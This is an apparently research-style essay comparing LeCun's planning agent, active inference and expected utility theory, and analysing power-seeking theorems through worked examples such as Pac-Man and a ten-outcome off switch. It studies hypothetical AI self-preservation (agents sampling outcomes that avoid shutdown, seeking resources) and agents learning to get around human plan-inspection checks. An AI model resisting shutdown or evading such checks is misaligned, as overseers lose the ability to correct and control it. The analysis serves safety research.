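The strongest point in LeCun's favour is that his agent plans explicitly. *Safety Implications of LeCun's path to machine intelligence* suggests that people could inspect the predicted states and block any plan that contains a catastrophe before the agent carries it out. This is harder with a policy that maps observations straight to actions. But people would need to understand the world model's representations, and the encoder is trained to make these easy to predict, not easy to interpret. The post also acknowledges that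 a capable agent could learn to get around the checks. Byrnes concludes that nobody yet knows what to put in the intrinsic cost, and that LeCun's proposal treats this as a detail. That criticism seems fair. Byrnes doesn't claim that the problem is unsolvable, and he works on it himself.

### Replacing the cost module

Leventov has proposed removing the cost module, partly in response to a question from Byrnes. He objected to adding selfish and social costs together. For example, if the designer gives the agent's own destruction an infinite cost, no social benefit can justify self-sacrifice, even when any reasonable ethics would require it.

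In his design, a large language model first writes plans for many imaginary situations, then repeatedly criticises and revises each one using textbooks on rationality, ethics, physics and other subjects. A GFlowNet then learns to produce plans in the world model's representations, along with written explanations that match the language model's examples. The GFlowNet takes over the actor's work and most of the world model's predictions. The agent samples plans that resemble the language model's revised plans, without a separate module to add up their costs.

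This changes the agent's structure and would avoid the mistake of adding incompatible costs, but it does not remove the preferences. The training examples define a reward distribution over plans, and the negative logarithm of that distribution is an energy, as Leventov's description makes clear. The preferences now depend on which plans the language model accepts, rather than on what is put in the cost module, and on whether the GFlowNet learns them correctly in unfamiliar situations. The GFlowNet could also learn to write convincing explanations for bad plans. Leventov suggests training it on the language model's rejected drafts as negative examples to reduce that risk.

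He was not very optimistic about his own proposal. Training the agent might cost orders of magnitude more than training the language model, and training its successors would always require such a model. He thought the agent would be worth building only if language models could be aligned well enough to serve as teachers but lacked some essential grounding in the physical world, and he considered that combination unlikely.

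## Is free energy a utility under another name?

LeCun's planner is an expected utility maximiser in different notation. Active inference is harder to classify because expected free energy contains other terms as well as an expected utility. How much those terms matter depends on the temperature and on what counts as an outcome.

### Turning preferences into utilities

An active inference agent has a preference distribution, P\*, where an economist's agent has a utility function. Sweeney, Ruiz-Serra and Harré (2025), in *Decision, Inference, and Information*, convert one into the other with a logarithm:

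u(o) = ln P\*(o).

If an observation's utility is the natural log of its preferred probability, an observation with a preferred probability of 0.5 has a utility of −0.693, and one with a preferred probability of 0.01 has a utility of −4.605. The average utility of the predicted observations is the preference term in expected free energy, so part of the objective is an expected utility. Utilities can also be converted into preferred probabilities. In 2012, *What is value—accumulated reward or evidence?* set out to show how prior beliefs could replace the cost functions of control theory.

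Sweeney and colleagues conclude that one can understand active inference as Bayesian decision theory carried out by approximate inference. The reference entry by Leventov and plex has moved towards a similar view. It no longer contrasts active inference with reward-based theories, as the earlier version did, and now calls it formally equivalent to "control as inference", a form of reinforcement learning that treats choosing actions as probabilistic inference.

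The terms that are not expected utility matter less as the temperature falls. Suppose that a designer starts from a reward R and makes P\* proportional to exp(βR), where β is the inverse temperature. If the agent can see which state it is in, expected free energy is the KL divergence between the states it predicts and the states it prefers:

G = −β · (expected reward) − (entropy of the predicted states) + constant.

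Suppose an agent can choose between two plans. The first gives a reward of 1 for certain. The second leads with equal probability to a state with reward 1 or a state with reward 0.5, so its expected reward is 0.75 and its entropy is 0.693. If we leave out the constant and flip the sign so that higher is better, a plan's score is β times its expected reward, plus its entropy. When β is 1, the plans score 1 and 1.443, and the agent chooses the second. When β is 10, they score 10 and 8.193, and it chooses the first. The switch comes at a β of about 2.8. With n possible states, the entropy cannot exceed ln n, so the agent never gives up more than (ln n)/β in expected reward. For a million states and a β of 100, that limit is about 0.14.

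Da Costa, Sajid and colleagues (2020) proved in *Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference* that, as β grows without limit, the sequence of actions with the lowest expected free energy also has the highest expected reward. If several sequences tie for the highest reward, the agent picks the one with the most entropy in its future states. The result still holds when states are hidden, provided the agent infers them exactly.

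However, the best fixed sequence of actions can be worse than a plan that responds to what the agent sees, such as following the cue in the T-maze. The standard active inference scheme compares fixed sequences, and Da Costa and colleagues found that it maximises reward only when the agent plans a single step ahead. A newer scheme, sophisticated inference, scores each action assuming that the agent will choose well later, whatever state it reaches. At zero temperature this is the same as backward induction, which solves the last decision first and works back to the present, and it maximises reward over any finite number of steps. The proofs assume that the agent knows how its actions change the world and which states are rewarding. They also require exact inference, which the published version of sophisticated inference generally replaces with an approximation.

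Advocates read such results differently. In *A reply to Byrnes on the Free Energy Principle*, Leventov argues that active inference is the more general theory because it yields reinforcement learning as a limiting case, but not vice versa. Both sides accept this limit but disagree about agents whose temperature is above zero.

### A coin toss that no utility function explains

Expected utility is linear in probabilities. If a fair coin decides between two plans, the expected utility of the toss is halfway between those of the plans, so the toss can never be better than both. KL divergence from a target distribution is not linear, so the toss can have a lower divergence than either plan.

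Suppose that P\* gives a probability of 1/2 to each of two outcomes, A and B. The divergences from P\* are:

- A for certain: 1 · ln(1/0.5) = ln 2 = 0.693
- B for certain: ln 2 = 0.693
- a fair toss between A and B: 0.5 · ln(0.5/0.5) + 0.5 · ln(0.5/0.5) = 0

The agent strictly prefers the toss to getting either outcome for certain. An expected utility maximiser could have this preference only if the average of U(A) and U(B) were higher than both, which is impossible.

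John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who founded modern utility theory in the 1940s, showed that an agent behaves like an expected utility maximiser if its preferences satisfy certain axioms. The agent above violates one of them, independence. If an agent prefers X to Y, independence requires it to prefer a mixture of X and some third option Z to a mixture of Y and Z in the same proportions. The agent above prefers the toss to A. If each of these is replaced with B half the time, the toss becomes a 25 percent chance of A and a 75 percent chance of B, while A becomes a fair toss. Independence therefore requires the agent to prefer the 25–75 mixture to the fair toss. But the 25–75 mixture has a divergence of 0.25 · ln 0.5 + 0.75 · ln 1.5 = 0.131 and the fair toss has a divergence of 0, so the agent prefers the fair toss.

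Sweeney and colleagues give the general relation:

expected utility = −(risk) − (entropy of the predicted outcomes).

Minimising risk is therefore the same as maximising expected utility plus entropy, so an agent that minimises risk would match the 80–20 ratio in the earlier example, while one that maximises ln P\* would always aim for the favoured observation. Entropy, which Sweeney and colleagues call a ceiling on achievable utility, limits only an agent that cannot make its outcomes more predictable.

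The argument works only if the coin decides something in the world. If A and B are readings from a noisy sensor, the ambiguity term adds 0.693 to the score of the toss, and all three options tie. The preference for the toss also weakens relative to reward as β rises. The agent will give up at most (ln 2)/β in reward to have the toss, which is 0.069 when β is 10, and at zero temperature the preference only breaks ties. It never disappears, because P\* gives two equally rewarding outcomes the same probability at every β. An expected utility maximiser might also toss a coin between equally good outcomes, but it would never give up reward to do so.

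Entropy-regularised reinforcement learning departs from expected utility in the same way, and so do GFlowNets, since they optimise an equivalent objective.

### Kuhn's bridge from economics

Kuhn set out to test the claim that expected utility theory is just a special case of active inference. The comparison relies on information-theoretic bounded rationality, which describes agents that can deliberate only so much. Such an agent begins with default probabilities P(s) for the states that might result. Deliberation moves it to new probabilities Q(s), and the KL divergence between the two measures how much deliberation this takes. The agent maximises

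F(Q) = E_Q[U(s)] − (1/β) · KL(Q‖P).

The best Q is proportional to P(s) · exp(βU(s)), a Boltzmann distribution weighted by the defaults. Kuhn takes this as the preference distribution P\*, and F then has the form of a free energy with its sign reversed:

F(Q) = [ln Z − KL(Q‖P\*)] / β,

where Z is the sum that normalises P\*. (Kuhn's printed result has an extra minus sign in front of the divergence, which appears to be a slip.) If Z is constant, maximising F means minimising the divergence from P\*, exactly as an active inference agent does when it can see the state.

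This result depends largely on the assumption that the default probabilities are the same for every action. Normally they depend on the action, and so do P\* and Z. Kuhn removes this dependence because active inference uses one preference distribution for all actions. With the dependence left in, the agent could match each action's own target perfectly, and it would compare actions by Z, the average of exp(βU) under that action's defaults. That average is again an expected utility, so the agent would no longer prefer coin tosses. Limited deliberation therefore turns a utility maximiser into an active inference agent only if the agent also has a fixed distribution to match.

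Even then, the two agents may have different preferences. Active inference papers often make P\* proportional to exp(R), whereas an economist first applies a utility function to the reward. Kuhn illustrates the difference with a paraglider who can climb one of two mountains separated by a chasm. The climb succeeds 60 percent of the time on the lower mountain, which is 1 kilometre high, and 40 percent of the time on the taller one, which is 1.5 kilometres high. If the climb fails, the paraglider ends up in the chasm, with a reward of 0. The table also includes a safe walk up a 1.2-kilometre hill, which Kuhn does not consider. Higher scores are better, and the active inference score is the expected height plus the entropy.

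| Option | Expected height | Entropy | Active inference (β = 1) | Utility = √height | Utility = height² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower mountain | 0.6 | 0.673 | 1.273 | 0.600 | 0.60 |
| Taller mountain | 0.6 | 0.673 | 1.273 | 0.490 | 0.90 |
| Safe hill | 1.2 | 0 | 1.200 | 1.095 | 1.44 |

The active inference agent is indifferent between the two mountains. A risk-averse economic agent, such as one whose utility is the square root of height, climbs the lower mountain, and a risk-loving one climbs the taller. Kuhn takes this as a case where expected utility can express caution that active inference lacks. But a designer could add that caution by building the square root into P\*. Kuhn doubts that subjective utility functions fit the physicalist philosophy behind active inference, but an engineer could still use one.

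The hill shows a more serious difference. It is higher than the lower mountain, so choosing it gives a better result than climbing that mountain even when the climb succeeds, and every agent whose utility rises with height prefers it. The active inference agent prefers the climb, because the chance of ending up in the chasm adds entropy. If the designer measures height in half-kilometres, every reward doubles, the mountains score 1.873 and the hill scores 2.4, and the agent chooses the hill. Rescaling a utility function never changes what an expected utility maximiser chooses, but in active inference it changes the temperature and so can change the agent's choice.

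This example also counts against the claim in *Active Inference as a Model of Agency* (Da Costa, Tenka and colleagues, 2024) that minimising risk leads to risk-averse decisions. Minimising risk has that effect when the bad outcome is improbable enough under P\*, but in this example it is not.

Kuhn's match fails in another way when the agent cannot see the state. Extending bounded rationality to states and observations together gives a divergence, D, which differs from expected free energy by the ambiguity term:

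D = G − (ambiguity).

Both objectives reward information gain equally, but D also favours varied observations when the variety is only noise. In the 80–20 example, the active inference agent avoids a noisy sensor that produces its preferred ratio. The bounded utility maximiser chooses that sensor because the plan has a D of 0. Millidge and colleagues proposed D as an alternative to expected free energy.

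### Redescribing the outcomes

A defender of expected utility can object that the coin example describes outcomes too coarsely. Perhaps the agent cares whether it got A from a toss or for certain. If "A after a toss" and "B after a toss" have a utility of 1, and the same outcomes without a toss have a utility of 0, the agent maximises expected utility after all.

Bales shows that this method always works. Suppose somebody pays a penny to swap an apple for a banana, another to swap the banana for a carrot, and a third to swap the carrot for an apple. Their preferences need not be cyclic, because they may value a banana at the first swap, a carrot at the second and an apple at the third. More simply, one can assign positive utility to whatever the agent does and zero to everything else. Every possible agent then counts as a maximiser, so calling an AI a maximiser does not help predict what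 it will do. Bales concludes that the model is informative only if we have independent grounds for limiting the AI's possible utility functions. He lists an earlier post by the AI researcher Richard Ngo with a similar worry in its title, "Coherent Behaviour in the Real World is an Incoherent Concept".

A reasonable rule is that utility should depend on what happens and not on how probable it was beforehand. The coin agent breaks this rule, because the score of a plan that ends in A depends on how likely it was to end in B. One can still call −G a utility of plans, which the agent maximises, but in that sense any agent that ranks its plans by a single number maximises a utility.

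Active inference has the same flexibility. According to *Active Inference as a Model of Agency*, any reinforcement learning agent that meets the theory's assumptions behaves like an active inference agent with some implicit predictions and preferences. If the predictions and preferences can be anything, this claim is as uninformative as saying that the agent maximises some utility. The comparison becomes informative once both functions are fixed, as they are for the paraglider.

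### Could a rival exploit the agent?

Omohundro expected competition to remove preferences like the one for coin tosses, and this one is easy to exploit. The agent values A and B equally and has A. A bookmaker offers to replace A with a toss between the two for a small fee, and the agent accepts. Once the coin lands, the agent again has one outcome for certain, so the bookmaker repeats the offer. After ten rounds, the agent has paid ten fees and has an outcome it values no more than the A it started with.

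The agent loses less if it can foresee all ten offers and cares only about what it ends up with. It then refuses the first nine, since those tosses would not affect the final odds, and pays only for the last. When β is 10, that fee is at most 0.069 units of reward.

Bales asks whether the threat of exploitation would turn advanced AIs into expected utility maximisers. The argument that it would has to show that an agent becomes exploitable if it violates any of four axioms: completeness (it can compare any two options), transitivity (if it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C), independence and continuity. Philosophers have such arguments for the first three but not for continuity. Active inference satisfies completeness and transitivity because it ranks plans by one number, but the coin agent violates independence, so the lack of an argument for continuity does not help active inference.

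Some active inference agents may violate continuity as well. Suppose an agent ranks X above Y and Y above Z. Continuity requires it to give up a guaranteed Y for a gamble between X and Z if the chance of Z is small enough. An agent whose P\* gives Z a probability of zero will never accept that gamble, because any chance of Z makes the divergence infinite. *Gradient-Free De Novo Learning* (Friston, Parr and colleagues, 2025) treats punishment much like this, as a constraint marking states where the agent is never found. Its planner excludes moves into punished states and then takes the shortest path to the nearest goal.

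Bales points out that an agent with such a preference would pay a penny to avoid a 10 percent chance of the forbidden outcome, and the same penny to avoid a 0.01 percent chance or any smaller one. An agent with finite utilities would stop paying once the chance was small enough. Paying however small the chance is strange behaviour, but it does not guarantee a loss, and Bales doubts that a rival could easily profit from it.

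His main objections are practical. To exploit an agent, a rival has to know its preferences and have the motive and means to use them. Obeying the axioms doesn't protect an agent against lies, threats or better-informed traders, so learning how the stock market works may help it more than obeying them. Exact expected utility calculations are also intractable for an agent with a detailed picture of the world. Company boards often decide by majority vote, which can produce cyclic preferences, yet companies survive fierce competition.

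An AI might even avoid correcting its inconsistencies when it trains a successor. If it prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, a consistent successor has to lose one of these preferences, and might then pay to get A instead of C. The original AI would consider that money wasted, because it prefers C to A.

Bales accepts a weaker conclusion, that the pressure to be competent will push advanced AIs towards approximate expected utility maximisation, mostly in situations where exploitation is a real risk. Active inference agents can move in that direction without a new architecture, because raising β brings them as close to maximising reward as their designers like. They will therefore remain different from reward maximisers only if someone has a reason to keep β low.

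### What the departure amounts to

People who call active inference a departure from utility maximisation make several claims about it, and some are much better supported than others.

One difference is that the goal is a distribution. Friston and colleagues write that the objective is to maximise the evidence for a model of rewarded behaviour, under constraints on cost, and "not to maximise reward or minimise cost". The coin example shows that this difference can be real, but its size in a working agent depends on P\*. In the nine-square grid with hard preferences, every wrong square carries a penalty of 6.9 nats, while spreading out over the squares can add at most ln 9, or 2.2 nats, of entropy, so the agent heads for the goal much as a maximiser would.

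The scope of the goal may also matter more for safety than its form. Bales, referring to work with Ngo, suggests that an AI is likely to seek resources and try to survive if its goals are hard to satisfy and cover long periods and large areas. A preference distribution can have that scope as easily as a utility function can.

Another claim is that beliefs and goals can be measured in the same unit. Sweeney and colleagues express both utility and information in nats, so that an agent can add them together and weigh them against the resources deliberation uses. The arithmetic is correct, but the scale of P\* implicitly sets how much reward equals one nat of information, as the units in the paraglider example showed, and the designer chooses that scale.

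Leventov goes further in his reply to Byrnes, writing, "Goals are just beliefs about the future." Byrnes had objected in *Why I’m not into the Free Energy Principle* that learning to predict and learning to act are different problems. If he expects a falling ball to bounce and it doesn't, he sees what he should have predicted and will expect no bounce next time. After a bad action, he doesn't find out which action would have been better, so he concludes that the brain needs a different algorithm for learning to act.

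Leventov answers that perception exists to guide action and that the two are coupled in one system, so researchers should study them together as well as separately. That is a fair defence of the unified view, but it does not refute Byrnes's distinction. The formulas also support Byrnes, since they separate the agent's predictions from its preferences.

The claim that information has value in itself has better support. Suppose a sealed box contains a coin, and whether it shows heads or tails will never affect anything else. An expected utility maximiser with no interest in the coin has no reason to look. An active inference agent would gain 0.693 nats by looking, and with a β of 10 it would give up as much as 0.069 in reward to open the box. But designers can add an intrinsic value for information to a reward maximiser, or leave it out of an active inference agent, as AXIOM's developers did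 in one test. Millidge and colleagues also found that it does not follow automatically from minimising free energy into the future.

Friston and colleagues give a more theoretical reason to value information. Their objective depends on beliefs about states, whereas reinforcement learning optimises a function of the states themselves, and they conclude that maximising reward is suboptimal by Bayesian standards. As evidence they cite slow learning, getting stuck in local optima and poor generalisation. These are faults of particular learning algorithms and don't show that reward maximisation is the wrong standard of optimality. When states are hidden, an ideal reward maximiser also plans using its beliefs about them, and sophisticated inference makes the same choices at zero temperature if its inferences are exact.

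The weakest claim, at least as a reason to expect different behaviour, is that the theory follows from physics. *Active Inference as a Model of Agency* derives expected free energy from the assumption that an agent responds deterministically to its environment. It defines the agent's preferences as P(s | h), the probability of a future s given the history h. Its predictions are P(s | a, h), the same probability once the agent's future actions a are specified. Because the complete course of the environment determines the actions, the rules of probability give

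P(s | h) = P(s | a, h) · P(a | h).

Taking logarithms and averaging gives the rule that actions with lower expected free energy are more probable. The rule is true, but "preferred" here means only "probable given the history", so an agent that reliably walks off cliffs counts as preferring to fall. The derivation doesn't show that an agent with goals specified in advance would pursue them by minimising expected free energy.

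Several advocates concede much of this. Friston and colleagues call the free energy description of self-organising systems "somewhat tautological", though useful for building models. Leventov and plex say that the free energy principle is mathematics that no experiment could refute, and that only proposals about how a particular system implements it are testable. Sweeney and colleagues say that the formulas can be derived from statistical physics, but treat minimising expected free energy as a modelling postulate, comparable to the assumption that people maximise expected utility. Leventov thinks the most coherent view is that active inference is inspired by the free energy principle, not derived from it, because the principle does not explain where an agent's goals come from or why it acts on them.

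Byrnes doubts that the principle is useful even as a way of thinking. In passages that Leventov quotes, he says that every concrete claim he has seen about the brain's algorithms was easier to discuss without it. He would describe a lizard that moves between warm and cool spots as a reinforcement learner with a reward for the right temperature, and he thinks that saying it "predicts" a constant body temperature only causes confusion. Leventov replies that neither description has priority and that scientists should find out which one predicts the lizard's behaviour better. He also points to DishBrain, a 2022 experiment based on active inference, in which neurons grown in a dish appeared to learn the game Pong within five minutes.

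DishBrain is evidence that the theory can lead to good experiments. It does not establish how the neurons learned, and Leventov accepts that another theory should be able to explain the result. He also expects active inference to fail eventually as a general theory of agency, because he thinks most cognitive systems cannot combine all their beliefs into one coherent probability distribution. He compares active inference to Newtonian mechanics, which physicists still use although they know it is not the final theory.

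## Why agents that sample outcomes still tend to keep options open

At temperatures above zero, an agent that samples outcomes can have preferences that no expected utility maximiser shares. It may still have reason to seek survival and resources, even though it does not insist on the best outcome. The mathematical results on power-seeking depend on how many outcomes each choice leaves open and how easily a change of goal redirects the agent from one outcome to another, and a sampler is as easy to redirect as a maximiser.

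### Optimal agents

The original theorems covered only maximisers. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, studied Markov decision processes, a standard model in which an agent moves between a finite number of states and collects a reward in each. They defined the power of a state s as the agent's ability to achieve a range of goals from there:

POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) · E[V(s) − R(s)].

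R(s) is the reward in state s, and V(s) is the largest total reward the agent can collect from s onwards. The discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, makes a reward t steps away count γ^t times as much as an immediate one. E averages over possible reward functions. If each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, a state the agent can never leave has a power of 1/2. If the agent can settle where it is or in one neighbouring state, the power is 2/3, because the larger of two such numbers averages 2/3.

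Turner and colleagues proved that, in environments with certain symmetries, most reward functions make it optimal to keep options open. Models of such environments often represent shutdown as a state the agent can never leave. An agent that maximises its long-run average reward will avoid shutdown under most reward functions because there are many other states where it could end up.

### Retargetable agents

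*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) drops the assumption that the agent acts optimally. In its simplest example, Pac-Man dies if he goes left, because a ghost is waiting, and can get a cherry or an apple if he goes right. Suppose that these three outcomes have utilities of 10, 5 and 0 in some order. The six possible ways to assign these utilities to the outcomes are together called an orbit. A maximiser chooses death in the two assignments that give death a utility of 10, and survives in the other four.

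A decision procedure is retargetable from a set of outcomes A to a set B if moving the numbers can make it favour B whenever it favours A. More precisely, let p(A | θ) be the probability that the procedure brings about an outcome in A when its goal is θ. The procedure is n-retargetable if there are n permutations that meet three conditions for every θ in the orbit with p(A | θ) > p(B | θ):

- each permutation turns θ into a goal under which B is more probable than A;
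- each of the resulting goals is one that the agent could have;
- two different permutations never produce the same goal, even from different starting points.

By the theorem, at least n times as many goals in every orbit then favour B as favour A. If k goals favour A, one permutation turns them into k different goals that favour B. Each further permutation gives k new ones, so the n permutations together give nk. In the Pac-Man example, two goals favour death. Swapping the utilities of death and the cherry gives two goals that favour survival, and swapping those of death and the apple gives two more.

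This argument does not require maximisation. The table gives the probability that Pac-Man dies under four procedures. The minimiser picks the outcome with the lowest utility, and the satisficer picks at random among outcomes with a utility of at least 3.

| Utility of death | Maximiser | Minimiser | Boltzmann sampler, temperature 1 | Satisficer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 0 | 0.993 | 0.5 |
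| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0.007 | 0.5 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | below 0.001 | 0 |

Each row covers two of the six goals. The maximiser, the minimiser and the sampler all favour survival under four goals and death under two. The satisficer favours survival under two goals and is indifferent under the other four. The chance of death averages one third in every column, the same as if Pac-Man picked one of the three outcomes at random.

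Turner and Tadepalli proved that several other procedures have the same tendency. One draws a fixed number of options at random and takes the best. Another is a quantiliser with a uniform base distribution, which picks at random from the best fraction of all the options. Their most general result covers any procedure whose choice probabilities depend only on the expected utilities of its options, provided that B contains n relabelled copies of A. Expected free energy includes terms besides expected utility, so active inference needs its own calculation.

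The theorem does not apply to a procedure that cannot be redirected by changing the utilities, such as one that sends Pac-Man left whatever his goal. But a procedure like that is of little use to anyone who wants to give a system different tasks.

### Ten outcomes and an off switch

Suppose a system has ten possible final outcomes. Switching off has a utility of 2, and each of the nine outcomes in which the system stays on has a utility of 0, so a maximiser switches off.

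A Boltzmann sampler over the ten outcomes gives each a weight of exp(utility/temperature). At temperature 1, switching off has a weight of e² = 7.39 and each of the others has a weight of 1, so the system switches off with probability 7.39/16.39 = 0.45. It is more likely to stay on, even though every outcome in which it stays on has a lower utility than switching off. At temperature 0.5, the weight of switching off rises to e⁴ = 54.6, and its probability rises to 54.6/63.6 = 0.86.

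In general, let k be the number of equally good outcomes in which the system stays on, and let d be the extra utility of switching off. Switching off is the more probable choice only if

d > T ln k.

The right-hand side is the free energy formula's entropy term for k equally likely outcomes. Here ln 9 is 2.20, so at temperature 1 the entropy term slightly exceeds the utility advantage of 2. The two are equal at a temperature of about 0.91.

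A GFlowNet whose reward is the exponential of utility would behave like the sampler at temperature 1. Entropy-regularised reinforcement learning without the backward rewards is even more biased, because it also weights each outcome by the number of routes to it. If one route leads to the off switch and six lead to each of the other outcomes, the probability of switching off falls to 7.39/61.39 = 0.12.

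Softer choice rules also usually leave the agent on. A quantiliser that picks from the best half of the ten outcomes, with a uniform base distribution, switches off with probability 0.2. A satisficer that accepts any outcome with a utility of at least 0 switches off with probability 0.1.

So far the goal has favoured shutdown, with a utility of 2. The table shows the probability of switching off when each of the other outcomes in turn has that utility instead and switching off has a utility of 0.

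| Outcome with utility 2 | Maximiser | Sampler, temperature 1 | Sampler, temperature 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switching off | 1 | 0.451 | 0.858 |
| Any one of the other nine | 0 | 0.061 | 0.016 |
| Average over all ten goals | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The maximiser stays on under nine of the ten goals. The cooler sampler favours staying on under the same nine, and the warmer sampler favours it under all ten.

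The averages are equal because the probabilities of the ten outcomes add up to one and each procedure assigns them by utility alone. Averaged over goals that give each outcome the high utility in turn, every outcome therefore has a probability of one tenth. Temperature does not change how often an agent stays on, averaged across goals, but it does matter once someone has chosen a goal. If the designer succeeds in making shutdown the best outcome, a maximiser always shuts down, while the warmer sampler does so less than half the time. The warmer sampler still shuts down 6 percent of the time if the designer gets the goal wrong, whereas a maximiser never does, but this offers little protection.

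A designer can fix the example by lowering the temperature, or by raising the utility of switching off to 7, which brings the probability of switching off at temperature 1 to 99 percent. Either change makes the system behave more like a maximiser, so sampling itself does not contribute to the fix.

### What the system samples

The result depends on what the outcomes are, so it does not make every sampler dangerous. A GFlowNet that designs molecules samples finished molecules, and none of these outcomes includes the GFlowNet staying on.

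A GFlowNet has a harmless version of the tendency to keep options open. Suppose it builds non-empty sets from ten items and every set has the same reward. Only 10 of the 1,023 possible sets contain a single item, so after choosing its first item the sampler continues about 99 percent of the time. The options it keeps open are only larger sets.

Some GFlowNets would sample plans for acting in the world, as in Leventov's proposed replacement for LeCun's cost module. Many plans require the system to keep running, and such a GFlowNet gives each of them some probability unless its reward is zero. If training has given low enough rewards to plans that resist shutdown, the system will rarely choose one, but that protection comes from the rewards, as it would for a maximiser.

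A system's tendency to keep its options open also depends on whether it samples final outcomes or individual movements. Turner and Tadepalli compare this to the difference between driving to a randomly chosen destination and turning the steering wheel at random. If Pac-Man moves at random, a ghost soon catches him. If he picks a final outcome at random and then finds his way to it, he usually has to survive for a while first.

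"Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power" illustrates the point with *Montezuma's Revenge*, a video game in which the player explores a temple full of traps. Suppose that four of the player's five possible first actions led to death, and only climbing down a ladder avoided it. A procedure that can be retargeted to any first action would then usually die, because most of the actions are fatal. A procedure that can be retargeted to any possible screen after 1,000 steps would usually survive and leave the first room, because far more screens are possible outside it.

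An agent can be retargeted towards distant outcomes only if it is capable enough to reach them. DQN, a reinforcement learning algorithm from 2015, explores too poorly to leave the first room under any of the reward functions in the analysis, so changing the reward could not redirect it to another room. Go-Explore, which came later and explores far better, probably could be redirected. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that better training methods will generally be more retargetable, since people value methods that can train agents for many tasks. A sampler that explores poorly may be safe for the same reason as DQN, but it would become less safe as it improved.

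### Do counts of goals describe real agents?

The theorems count goals, but designers do not choose goals at random. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that some permutations of a reward function are more likely in practice than others, and that designers usually try to specify a good one. *The Veto Variable* (2026) also stresses that the theorems describe tendencies across goals, not facts about any fixed agent. It leaves open the empirical question of whether today's most advanced systems represent shutdown as a cost.

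The philosopher David Thorstad turns this into an objection in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026). He describes an agent that assigns a value of 3 to shutting down and at most 2 to anything else. Most permutations of its values would make it stay on, but it shuts down because it maximises the values it has. It doesn't necessarily have those values by luck. Somebody who would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her could not easily have ended up with those values swapped. Adding blackmail and murder to the options multiplies the permutations that favour crime, but has almost no effect on the chance that this person commits a crime. Thorstad expects the same of a capable AI trained on reasonable data.

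Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar of DeepMind had already tried to bring training into the theory in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023), which considers every goal that would have produced the agent's behaviour in training. There can be several such goals. In CoinRun, a simple video game, the coin is always at the end of the level during training, so "reach the coin" and "reach the end" fit the agent's behaviour equally well. When researchers moved the coin, the trained agent ignored it and ran to the end.

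Training does not restrict the values of states the agent never visited, so permuting those values gives another goal that fits the training. Suppose the agent reaches a new situation in which it can either shut down or go to any of n states that it can revisit indefinitely. Swapping the value of shutdown with the value of one of these states turns a goal that favours shutdown into one that does not. By the counting theorem, the share of goals fitting the training that favour staying on is at least n/(n + 1), or at least nine in ten if there are nine such states.

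The proof assumes that rewards are never negative, that the agent cares enough about the future, and that none of the training states can be reached from the new situation. It also assumes that the agent collects the reward for shutdown only once. With a discount rate of 0.9, one unit of reward at every step adds up to 10, so the agent stays on unless it values shutdown at least ten times as highly as the best state in which it could settle. This favours survival independently of the counting argument. Turner and colleagues avoid this bias in their main model by letting an agent that has shut down keep collecting the reward for that state.

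Krakovna and Kramar assume that training picks at random from the goals that fit. This is the assumption that bears most on Thorstad's objection, and they list it among the simplifications that need further work. Their theorem shifts the disagreement to how training generalises, but does not settle it. Thorstad thinks that broad training leaves less room for bizarre goals, and reports that GPT-4o refused when he asked whether it would give everybody tumours to speed up cancer research. This shows that the model recognises the problem when somebody describes it, but it is much weaker evidence about what an agent would do over a long task in an unfamiliar situation.

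Thorstad's objection is as strong for a low-temperature sampler as for a maximiser, but it is weaker at higher temperatures. The sampler in the ten-outcome example stayed on 55 percent of the time even though its goal favoured shutdown, and this result involved no permutation. Good values are not enough for such a system if its temperature is too high for the number of outcomes it can reach.

### Counting states that make no difference

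Thorstad also asks what happens if designers replace the single off state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorems imply that most goals favour entering it. This would be an easy solution to the problem, unless a sophisticated agent would see that the Dreamland states are all much the same and value them alike. Thorstad is sympathetic to that objection but points out that it undermines the original argument, because if an agent can treat a thousand states as one, the number of states on each side of a choice is a poor guide to what it will do.

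This objection affects maximisers and samplers differently. If designers divide the off state into ten versions and give each a utility of 2, a maximiser with that goal still switches off, and only the count of other possible goals changes. But if a sampler treats the ten versions as separate outcomes, its probability of switching off at temperature 1 rises from 0.45 to 73.9/82.9 = 0.89, the same as if the designers had raised the utility of a single off state by ln 10, or 2.3. Dividing the other outcomes instead would lower that probability. A sampler's behaviour therefore depends on how it divides the world into outcomes, as well as on its utilities and temperature.

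In a further objection, Thorstad separates the claim that many agents will pursue power from the much stronger claim that they will pursue it until they have permanently disempowered humanity. Most people want money, for example, but few rob banks to get it. The theorems concern keeping options open, and Turner and colleagues only conjecture that optimal agents would also accumulate resources at the expense of others. The same gap exists for agents that sample outcomes. In the ten-outcome example, waiting for the next job and seizing a data centre both count as staying on.

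### When power predicts a choice

The philosopher Christian Tarsney is more sympathetic to instrumental convergence. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), he considers an expected utility maximiser whose goals are unknown, so that no outcome is more likely than another to have a high utility. The agent moves through a tree of choices and chance events. At each point it has access to a set of lotteries, which are probability distributions over final outcomes.

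On his simplest definition, one position gives more power than another if it offers all the same lotteries and at least one more. The agent is then more likely to choose the more powerful position. If the extra lotteries extend the set of lotteries in every direction, the agent almost certainly chooses that position, and would accept some small risk to get it. Survival roughly fits the definition, because an agent that survives can usually do nothing and get the same lottery as if it had been destroyed.

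Tarsney's proofs concern maximisers, but we can work out what a sampler would do in the simplest case. Suppose one door leads to A or B, and a second leads to A, B or C. A maximiser whose favourite is A has no reason to prefer either door. A sampler that treats each combination of door and outcome as a separate plan takes the second door more often, whatever its utilities. If they are all equal, it takes that door three times in five.

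Real choices usually open some possibilities and close others. Tarsney proves that, in such cases, no measure of power can rank every pair of positions and still predict which one an agent with unknown goals is more likely to choose. His proof works for three or more outcomes. With ten, it compares two positions. The first lets the agent rule out any one outcome, leaving the other nine with a probability of 1/9 each. The second lets it raise any one outcome to a probability of 1/4, leaving the other nine with 1/12 each.

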